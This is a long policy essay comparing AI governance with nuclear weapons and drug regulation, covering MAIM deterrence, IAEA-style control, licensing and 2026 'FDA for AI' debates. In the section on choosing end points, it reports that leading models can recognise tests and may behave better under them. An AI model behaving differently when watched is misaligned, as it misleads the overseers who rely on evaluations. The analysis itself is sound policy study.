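| Control | Advanced chips and the largest training sites | Before training | An international agency | Treaty, inspections, export controls | Copies of finished models; everyday uses |
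| Deterrence | Rivals' attempts to build AI far beyond human ability | While a project is under way | Intelligence services and armed forces | Threats of sabotage | Misuse and accidents with systems that nobody thought worth sabotaging |
| Licensing | Developers and their most capable models | Before building, then throughout operation | An expert domestic agency | Licenses, risk limits, incident reports, insurance | Foreign developers; models that anyone can already download |

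### Racing

American officials mostly use the race version of the analogy. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In November 2025 the White House compared its Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science, with the Manhattan Project. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised, in capital letters, an American victory.

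The Manhattan Project combined public money, secrecy and haste, but AI companies already have the money. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* puts the project's cost at about $30 billion in today's dollars. In its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4 percent of US economic output, and the same share of today's output would be roughly $120 billion. The investors in Stargate, a single private data-center venture, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. A columnist who calls for a new Manhattan Project therefore needs to explain what the government would add.

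A government following the Manhattan Project analogy could add security. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how the Army guarded the wartime sites, watched the workers it had cleared and coordinated its counterintelligence with the FBI, but notes that today's race relies on mathematics and model designs that are already known. Soviet spies also got inside the wartime project, despite its reputation for secrecy, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in 2022 that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rival AI teams would stay close behind. He saw this as a reason not to leave safety work until just before the finish, because a secret lead would not last long enough to do it.

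Whether a country decides to race depends on what it believes about its rival. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a sprint for the bomb in June 1942 because his armaments chief and physicists expected it to take three to four years. The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District two months later, so American scientists spent much of the war racing an opponent who had mostly dropped out. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see a similar danger now. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that an American sprint could provoke it to start. The United States might then lose the race or end up in a war, or humanity might lose control of the AI, whoever built it.

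A "Sputnik moment" also suggests a race, but it supports different policies from a Manhattan Project. The investor Marc Andreessen used the phrase in January 2025 about a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policies that followed the Soviet satellite of October 1957 were mostly public and civilian, including a new space agency and federal money for science teaching and student loans. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the bomb itself, arguing that talent and steady research funding made the difference. A government that accepted this would put more effort into visas and university grants than into a remote, guarded research site.

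Experts who draw on the nuclear analogy also disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable, because the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AI matches human abilities, when rivals may misjudge each other. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war.

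### International control

The control version dates from the first year after Hiroshima. In March 1946, the US State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority control the world's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. In June, Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations, adding penalties that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

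A less ambitious approach did more or less succeed. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, five states keep their nuclear weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament, while the others renounce such weapons and get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian facilities to check that nobody diverts material to bombs, but it doesn't own the material or run the plants. A reporter who writes that someone wants "international control" of AI should find out whether that person means an authority that owns the technology or one that inspects it.

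Most proposals to govern AI on the nuclear model call for inspections. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested something like the IAEA for superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent agency (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also pointed to the IAEA as a guiding example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe modeled a plan called "Chips for Peace" on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to nonmembers. The same year, Emery-Xu and colleagues returned to the 1946 idea of international control of atomic energy and argued that AI might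 need control on that scale.

The idea has conservative supporters too. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026), a column for the website Townhall, recommends applying the lessons of nuclear weapons policy to AI.

In these plans, advanced chips take the place of fissile material. Klyman and Piliero, who are otherwise critical of the analogy, accept this part of it. Training a leading model requires a large number of specialized chips, just as making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of that computing power.

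But a treaty limit on AI chips would need revising more often than one on plutonium. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as training methods improve. If it halved every year, a developer would need only one thirty-second as many chips after five years. A limit on chips would delay developers, but it would have to fall just as fast to keep covering the same capability.

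Writers who cite nuclear treaties as a success should also check their current state. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the year's NPT review conference ended without consensus. Its researchers doubt that anyone can rebuild the Cold War's treaty-based approach now that there are three nuclear "peers". Yet they think concern about AI has created some momentum for cooperation, and that the powers might agree more easily on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear issues.

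### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear permanent domination or a disaster that engulfed everyone. They would therefore sabotage the project, covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks, and with missiles if nothing else worked. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying. The strategy's other two parts are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the American economy more competitive.

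MAIM has a different logic from nuclear deterrence, and a little algebra from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows where they part. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys all of the other side's weapons, V the gain if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the strike. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when

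πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

A rational attacker would strike only if the prize were larger than V\*. With D = 100 and I = 1, the prize must exceed about 12 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10 percent chance. Submarines that can survive an attack and fire back keep π low, so both sides can wait.

The paper assumes that the winner of a race to AI that matches or exceeds people would dominate completely, leaving the loser unable to retaliate. If the winner lost control of its AI, the loser would be ruined too. Waiting therefore no longer protects anyone. This conclusion depends on the assumption of total dominance, and the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal.

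Hendrycks and colleagues make up for the missing retaliation by having states attack before a rival finishes its AI project. Their closest precedent is therefore the sabotage of nuclear programs, such as Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Such attacks have a mixed record. Scholars still argue about whether the Osirak raid slowed Iraq's program or led Iraq to continue it in secret, and according to Perry World House, American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate its program away have not succeeded so far. Journalists who compare MAIM to the standoff between the superpowers make it sound more reliable than if they compared it to the attacks on Iraq or Iran.

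MAIM also works only if AI projects stay visible and easy to damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that if companies learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. That vulnerability conflicts with the race version, whose supporters want the best possible security around AI laboratories. It also conflicts with another use of deterrence theory. In 2022 Seth Baum and colleagues suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure, the same attacks MAIM relies on.

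*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to such criticism that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an overwhelming advantage. On this view, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts a policy, and governments can only make it more stable. This prediction is plausible for states that believe superintelligence is close, but it has little bearing on states that don't notice, or that notice too late.

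### Licensing AI like a reactor

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Klyman and Piliero report that he has also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that regulates American nuclear plants. The resulting policy is quite close to the one that follows from the medicines analogy, but a drug regulator judges a product before its sale, whereas a nuclear regulator approves a plant before construction and inspects it until it closes.

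Researchers have since developed more detailed proposals. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues argued for "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits a regulator set in advance. Other researchers have written about incident reporting and suggest deciding beforehand which events count as incidents. Gabriel Weil and others have debated how to make AI companies pay for disasters. In a 2024 study, Cristian Trout draws on nuclear liability law, which holds a plant's operator responsible even if another company made the faulty part, often caps the operator's liability, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

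Setting the limits is difficult. The American nuclear regulator's benchmark is less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers check a reactor against it by estimating how often each pump, valve and power line fails, listing the combinations of failures that would damage the core, and adding up their probabilities. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so a developer who claimed that the risk of catastrophe was below one in 10,000 would have to get the number by some other method. In Gentner's terms, the analogy easily carries over the license without the engineering that justifies it.

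*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses the same history to argue against haste. At the height of the Cold War, American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analyzing such risks, and military and other safety-critical systems must still meet established risk thresholds. The paper argues that exempting AI from these thresholds for the sake of national security would make the country less secure.

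Opponents of licensing have a nuclear example too. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. How much of that is the regulator's fault is disputed, but a reader who thinks of Vogtle will expect "a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI" to cause delays. A less familiar part of the commission's history bears on who should license AI. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because they conflicted. Anyone who proposes giving AI licensing to a department that is also trying to win the AI race should explain why the same conflict would not arise.

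### Hatz's case for the analogy

Many of these proposals appear in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, in which Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

1. How a transformative technology develops in its first years, and how people first try to govern it.
2. International security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence.
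3. International institutions and agreements.
4. Domestic safety regulation.

The areas partly overlap with the four versions above. The early years include the plans of 1946 and Szilard, the physicist who tried to get colleagues to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Hatz also notices that earlier studies often looked at the 1940s, while more recent ones look at the later decades of inspectors, treaties and power plants.

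Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology has three uses that don't require the two to be closely alike. Hatz is responding to critics, who usually say the two are too different for the comparison to help. First, the comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe the strategic situation, including how it differs from the Cold War. Second, it serves as a warning of failures. Third, it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because readers who learn that the United States once conditionally offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body may be less quick to dismiss a similar idea for AI.

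The argument is strongest for the concepts. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the dilemmas of an arms race with features of a patent race, without assuming that AI resembles a bomb. They found that investing in safety can sometimes increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. They also found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

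The claim about warnings is weaker, because a warning is also an inference from the past. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have made American dominance permanent, and they conclude that rivals will reject AI plans that would do the same. That follows only if today's rivals have similar motives. A warning from history therefore has to pass the same causal test as a recommendation, which is easy to overlook because warnings sound cautious.

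Hatz's review leaves out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations for AI, or without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, so it would miss authors who looked at nuclear history and found nothing to recommend. The 43 works it includes show what scholars can do with the analogy when they have thirty pages to qualify it, whereas a newspaper reader usually gets one sentence.

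### Which objections hit which version

Five objections to the analogy recur: AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies build it, people can copy it easily, it is hard to detect, and experts disagree about its risks. These objections are stronger against some versions of the analogy than others.

The general-purpose objection is most serious for international control. Klyman and Piliero stress that nuclear energy has lines between peaceful and military use. An inspector, for example, can look for uranium enriched far beyond what an ordinary power plant needs. AI has no such lines, since a system that helps chemists find a new drug could also help someone make a neurotoxin. States would have to set limits by some other measure, such as computing power, or ban particular military uses. The objection also applies to calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, and most of the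 scholars Hatz reviews avoid the term for this reason.

Private ownership of AI weakens the race version of the analogy most. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two, whereas the US government was the wartime bomb's only customer and owned the laboratory. Licensing works quite well with private ownership, since utilities and other companies run most American reactors.

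Nuclear history offers no good answer to the problem of copying. A bomb's blueprint is useless without the fissile material, but someone who obtains a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can easily remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and that models just one generation behind the best are free to download. Restrictions on chips therefore have to work before training ends. Copying also limits what licensing can achieve, since a regulator can't recall copied weights the way it can close a reactor.

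The problem of detection has the best answers. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to a ban on all nuclear tests, but still disagreed about how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow offered two or three. That summer they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and went on testing underground. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats those talks as a warning for AI agreements, but they also suggest starting with whatever rivals can check. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that states could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on hardware and developed the methods early. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise hold that outsiders can verify and independently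 audit limits on the development of the most advanced AI.

People do disagree about AI's risks, and several authors contrast this with the common fear after Hiroshima. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the Baruch Plan failed less than two years after the bombing despite that shared fear. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the superpowers agreed on the NPT two decades later because they had become vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

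### Options the analogy adds and hides

Comparing AI to the bomb raises international options that the other three families of analogy rarely do, such as inspections, shared limits on hardware and hotlines between rivals. Klyman and Piliero give the example of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A company or government could likewise give its rivals a technique that makes AI safer, because it would benefit if they used it.

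Gibbons finds another parallel in the rules for ordering a nuclear launch. An American president can order one alone, and members of Congress have introduced bills to require someone else's agreement before a first use. The heads of a few AI companies make similarly solitary decisions about releasing models. The analogy might lead a legislator to ask who besides the chief executive must approve a release, a question people rarely raise when they compare AI with electricity.

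Gibbons nevertheless thinks that nuclear analogies are steering policy off course, because AI causes harm differently. A nuclear weapon does damage when its owner uses it, while an AI model may do harm long after its release, when strangers misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs*, who see no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". A policy that guards the laboratory but ignores the product's hundreds of millions of users would miss much of this harm.

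The analogy hides liability less completely than it hides other issues. The race and deterrence versions leave it out, because nobody sues over a weapon that a state builds for itself. The licensing version includes it, but the model there is a rare catastrophe with one responsible operator. Neither nuclear law nor the treaties offer much help to someone who has lost money because a chatbot gave bad tax advice. Rules on misleading advertising, privacy and defective products are much closer to that person's problem.

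CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* keeps the nuclear analogy but proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison than nuclear war. It reasons that AI is already causing cascades of damage through disinformation and polarization, and that an all-or-nothing image of war draws attention away from them. The new comparison would return attention to present harms, but it is even more frightening and is still little help in thinking about jobs.

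*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) unintentionally illustrates the gap. When comparing AI to nuclear technology, Makrehchi recommends independent audits, incident reporting and export controls. He recommends retraining programs, wage insurance and competition policy only when comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution. One author's sorting can't show which policies newspaper readers would think of, but neither the Baruch Plan nor the NPT addresses job loss.

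## Medicines: approval before release

Medicines are ordinary commercial products that millions of people use and that sometimes hurt them, so comparing AI with them draws attention to everyday harms that the bomb analogy leaves out. Americans usually make the comparison by calling for "an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Most people who use the phrase are thinking only of pre-market approval. Approval is one step in a procedure that often takes ten years, and it would work badly without the other steps.

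### How a drug reaches the pharmacy

1. *Laboratory evidence.* The company tests the compound on cells and animals to learn how toxic it is and what dose people might tolerate. It sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop it from starting trials on people.
2. *Phase 1.* Researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
3. *Phase 2.* Up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug, which gives a first idea of whether it works.
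4. *Phase 3.* Several hundred to several thousand patients take part in a comparison, usually randomized, with a placebo or an existing treatment.
5. *Decision.* FDA scientists examine the data and weigh benefits against risks for one stated use, such as high blood pressure in adults.
6. *Labeling.* The label gives the use, the dose and the known dangers. The company may not advertise the drug for anything else.
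7. *Monitoring and withdrawal.* The company must report side effects, and the FDA also looks for them in health records. It can demand new warnings or withdraw its approval.

Before a trial, the company and the FDA agree on its end points, the results that will count as success. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explains that some end points are surrogates, which show up sooner than the result that matters. A shrinking tumor, for example, can stand in for a cancer's remission.

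By the FDA's rough figures, 70 percent of drugs get through Phase 1, a third of those get through Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those get through Phase 3. Only about one in sixteen gets through all three, although each looked promising to the company that paid for its trials. This is a good reason not to rely on a developer's confidence in its product.

Trials still miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of producing no cases, since (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. Once a million people take the drug, it will harm about a hundred of them. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

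### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The FDA gained most of its powers after scandals. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred Americans, many of them children. The next year Congress barred companies from marketing a new drug until they had sent the FDA evidence of its safety.

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the application to sell it in the United States since September 1960. She thought the safety evidence was too weak, though at first she worried about nerve damage rather than birth defects. The Washington Post told her story in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a new drug law.

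That law required companies to prove that a drug works, which was an odd response to thalidomide. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the existing safety rule had kept it off the American market. The efficacy requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years investigating the high prices of drugs, including some that he thought did little good. His bill was in trouble until thalidomide made it urgent. The law also ended approval by default. Under the 1938 rules, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object by a deadline, but since 1962 it has had to wait for the FDA's approval.

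After an AI disaster, Congress might likewise pass whatever bill was ready, whether or not it would have prevented the disaster. The lawyer Andrew Tutt, who proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, hoped that governments could learn from the FDA's history without repeating it. But every major step in that history came after people had died or been seriously injured, so it offers little evidence that legislators will act before people are harmed.

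### Does the mapping hold?

| Policy question | For a drug | For AI, if the analogy holds |
|---|---|---|
| What is regulated? | One compound for one stated use | One version of a model, or one product built on it |
| At what moment? | Before human trials, before sale and after sale | Before outside testing, before release and after release |
| By whom? | A civilian agency with its own scientists | A new agency, or existing regulators of health, finance and so on |
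| With what instrument? | Refusal of approval, then labels, incident reports and withdrawal | The same |
| What does the analogy leave out? | — | Misuse by others, rivalry between states, copies that nobody can recall, and often the cost of delay |

A drug trial is a guide to later use only if the drug stays the same, and a manufacturer that wants to change the formula has to go back to the FDA. AI developers often update their models within weeks, and their customers train the models further or connect them to new tools. A test done before release may therefore reveal little about the version people are using a few months later.

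A general-purpose model also has no stated use. The same system can write wedding speeches and computer code, and AI Now Institute researchers point out that its makers rarely claim anything specific enough to test. Drugs are less closely tied to a stated use than the analogy suggests, since doctors may prescribe them for unapproved ones. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that this accounted for about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs. But a doctor has a duty to the patient, and nobody with such a duty oversees a person's use of a chatbot.

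The hardest part is choosing end points, the outcomes a trial measures. A trial of a blood pressure pill can measure blood pressure, but there is no agreed measure of a chatbot's harmlessness. AI companies favor red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. The company usually chooses the methods, and a list of faults doesn't show how often they occur in normal use or whether the model does any good. Unlike a pill, a model may also recognize that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models often could. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results don't reliably predict how it will behave in later use.

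### Where to put the gate

Supporters of drug-style rules mainly reply that developers can release a model in stages, regulators can approve particular uses instead of the whole model, and both can watch what happens after release.

The fullest proposal is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), from a British research organization that interviewed 20 experts. News stories about "an FDA for AI" usually mention drugs, but this paper is modeled on the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices, its highest-risk group, which includes pacemakers and some software. It concludes that foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products, are at least as complex as these devices and may be as dangerous. Under its plan:

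- Developers would tell a regulator about large training runs in advance and document their data and models.
- A foundation model would have to pass an approval gate before release, with audits by third parties and perhaps a trial in real-world conditions.
- High-risk uses, such as those in medicine, would face a second gate run by the agency for that sector.
- Developers would report incidents and near misses, and would have to restrict or retire a model that proved harmful.

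The AI Now Institute, an American group critical of large technology companies, reached a more cautious view after bringing together experts on drugs and AI. It neither endorses nor rejects a new agency, and calls "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thinks FDA-style review works best for a particular application, where someone can check whether the product does what its seller promises. It recommends at least mandatory documentation for foundation models, and suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for them.

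Which institute is right depends on the harm. An agency can test a hiring program for discrimination without approving the underlying model. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack will never submit that use for approval, so only a check on the model itself, or on access to it, could catch it. Approval by use therefore suits a product with many uses but works poorly against misuse. It can allow even a drug as dangerous as thalidomide, which the FDA approved in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent pregnancy.

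The FDA already has some experience regulating software that changes. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for seriously considering approval of the most capable models once governments have made certain preparations, notes that the agency had authorized more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024. Makers of such devices can now describe planned updates in advance and get them authorized together with the product. This works when the maker can foresee the changes, as with a program that reads one kind of scan, but the developer of a general-purpose model often can't foresee them.

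Staged release of an AI model resembles the three phases of drug trials only if a bad result can stop the next stage. Letting a few chosen companies use a model first is sensible, but without end points (outcomes chosen in advance to judge the results), it is closer to a product preview than to a Phase 2 trial.

AI companies could monitor their products better than drug makers do. Carpenter (2024) reports that the US government's National AI Advisory Committee has called for an AI version of the reporting system for drug side effects. The FDA depends heavily on doctors noticing and reporting problems, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can search the records of its use and switch the model off within minutes. It can do neither for a model that people have downloaded. The AI Now Institute also stresses that the person harmed is often not the user. For example, a job applicant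 rejected by a hiring program may never learn that an AI was involved.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

Officials and witnesses have used the comparison in Washington for several years. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime". On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration might order a process for releasing new models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

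The draft order that followed was very different from drug approval. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a plan under which companies could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before launch, and the National Security Agency would run classified tests. Görgen contrasts this with the FDA, a civilian agency that invites public comment on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. President Trump called off the signing on May 21, after calls from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and his former AI adviser David Sacks, and said the order might hinder the American lead over China.

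Trump signed a revised version on June 2. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that it cut the 90 days to 30. Like the draft, it ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so nobody could refuse a release under it. A reporter who hears an official promise an FDA for AI can quickly test the comparison by asking who could refuse a release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order nevertheless laid the groundwork for a mandatory system, which is roughly what Sacks feared.

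By July the administration had turned to a different comparison and was considering a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). This comparison suggests a different regulator, because the industry would help run the watchdog.

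Meanwhile, legislators worked on stronger powers. The September draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In November, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes outside checks on developers' work and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), never mentions drugs or the FDA. In 2026, members of Congress thus proposed something closer to a veto without using the drug comparison, which the White House used for a plan that had no veto.

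### The dispute over delay

Sacks attacked the idea again at a G20 meeting in September. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disaster". He argued that new medicines can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. He said governments should rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products. If companies kept releasing models at that pace and each took a year to review, the public would always be about six models behind.

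A simple inequality shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *b* be the extra benefit per month of the new product over what people already have, *T* the months of delay, *p* the chance that the product is seriously harmful, *H* the harm it would then do, and *q* the chance that the review would prevent it. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, waiting is worthwhile if

p·q·H > b·T.

If one model in a hundred is seriously harmful and the review would catch half of those, the harm must be more than 200 times the benefit lost to the delay for the review to be worthwhile. A possible catastrophe easily exceeds that threshold, but a minor harm such as a slightly ruder chatbot doesn't, which is a reason to review only the most capable models. The least certain number is *q*. Drug trials have a decades-long record of failures, but nobody knows how often a pre-release test would catch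 a dangerous AI model. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. That is slightly overstated, since by Görgen's account a Commerce Department center had carried out 40 pre-release evaluations by May. But outsiders never see the results, so they can't learn much about *q* from them.

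The history of drug regulation supports both sides of the debate over requiring approval before release. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 law, though critics replied that other causes contributed and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Regulators also have more incentive to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid delaying a useful one, because reporters can interview a harmful drug's victims, but nobody can identify the people a delayed drug would have saved. In the 1980s, AIDS patients made the people harmed by delays visible by protesting in person, and the FDA then created a faster approval route that relies on surrogate end points.

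UChicago News' *Are your medications safe and effective* reports the physician Jerry Avorn's criticism that the faster route has let more than half of new drugs onto the market before their makers proved that the drugs help people. A regulator under pressure to approve AI models quickly would be similarly tempted to accept benchmark scores instead of proof of benefit, as drug regulators do with tumor shrinkage.

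### What the comparison adds and hides

Unlike the internet and electricity analogies, comparing AI with medicines puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also suggests that a regulator should be able to order a product's withdrawal. Since 1962, drug makers have had to show that their products work as well as being safe, whereas most proposals for AI concern only safety. A legislator could require the same proof from a company that claims its software picks the best job applicants. The AI Now Institute adds that the approval requirement made companies produce much of what is now known about how drugs work, and that doctors and insurers provide a second check by refusing drugs they distrust, a check with few equivalents in AI.

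Comparing AI to medicines makes it easy to overlook rivalry between states. A country that delays approving a drug can still buy it later, and the United States was lucky to be late with thalidomide, because patients elsewhere had already revealed the harm. Governments that expect AI to decide military or economic power won't see delay as so harmless. The comparison is also misleading about recall, because regulators can recall pills from pharmacies but not open-weight models, which anyone can download.

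The comparison with medicines also tends to obscure the cost of compliance. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that this cost could leave the market to a few large companies, and both institutes worry that a regulator might depend on the industry for expertise or money. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of the existing law that applies to AI, had $430 million in 2023.

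### In policy papers and in the news

The AI Now Institute calls the FDA the most cited model in proposals for stronger AI regulation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute calls it one of the most cited. The comparison's share of news coverage is unknown. In the 2026 stories it usually came from a quoted source, and it clustered around remarks by Hassett in May, Sacks in September and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, in October. Hinton's proposal led to a headline about "an FDA-Style Approval System" in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that he had encountered the idea at a closed briefing for US senators. In that case the comparison moved from a policy discussion to the news, the reverse of the path that people who worry about journalists' analogies usually imagine.

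The medicines analogy is therefore probably more common in papers about regulation than in AI news as a whole. Some news pieces that mention it are also hostile to it. The Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) repeated the phrase "like an FDA drug" as evidence that the White House had gone wrong.

Testing before release can be popular without a comparison to medicines. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 79 percent of 1,202 American adults favored a government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Respondents first read arguments for and against regulation, and majorities found the arguments against it convincing too. A January 2022 poll found 52 percent support for pre-approval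 of certain AI systems, which it described as akin to the FDA's. The two surveys asked different questions more than three years apart, so the gap does not show that mentioning the FDA lowers support.

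## The internet: light rules, later regret and the dot-com crash

Sacks's alternative to an FDA for AI was to rely on existing laws while companies kept releasing new models. The United States treated the internet in much the same way in the 1990s, and opponents of new AI rules often cite the result. But people draw at least three lessons from the internet's history. The first is that light regulation let the industry grow, and the second is that governments then waited too long to regulate social media. The third comes from the dot-com crash of 2000–02, when internet companies' shares collapsed, and it concerns investors, debt and financial regulators.

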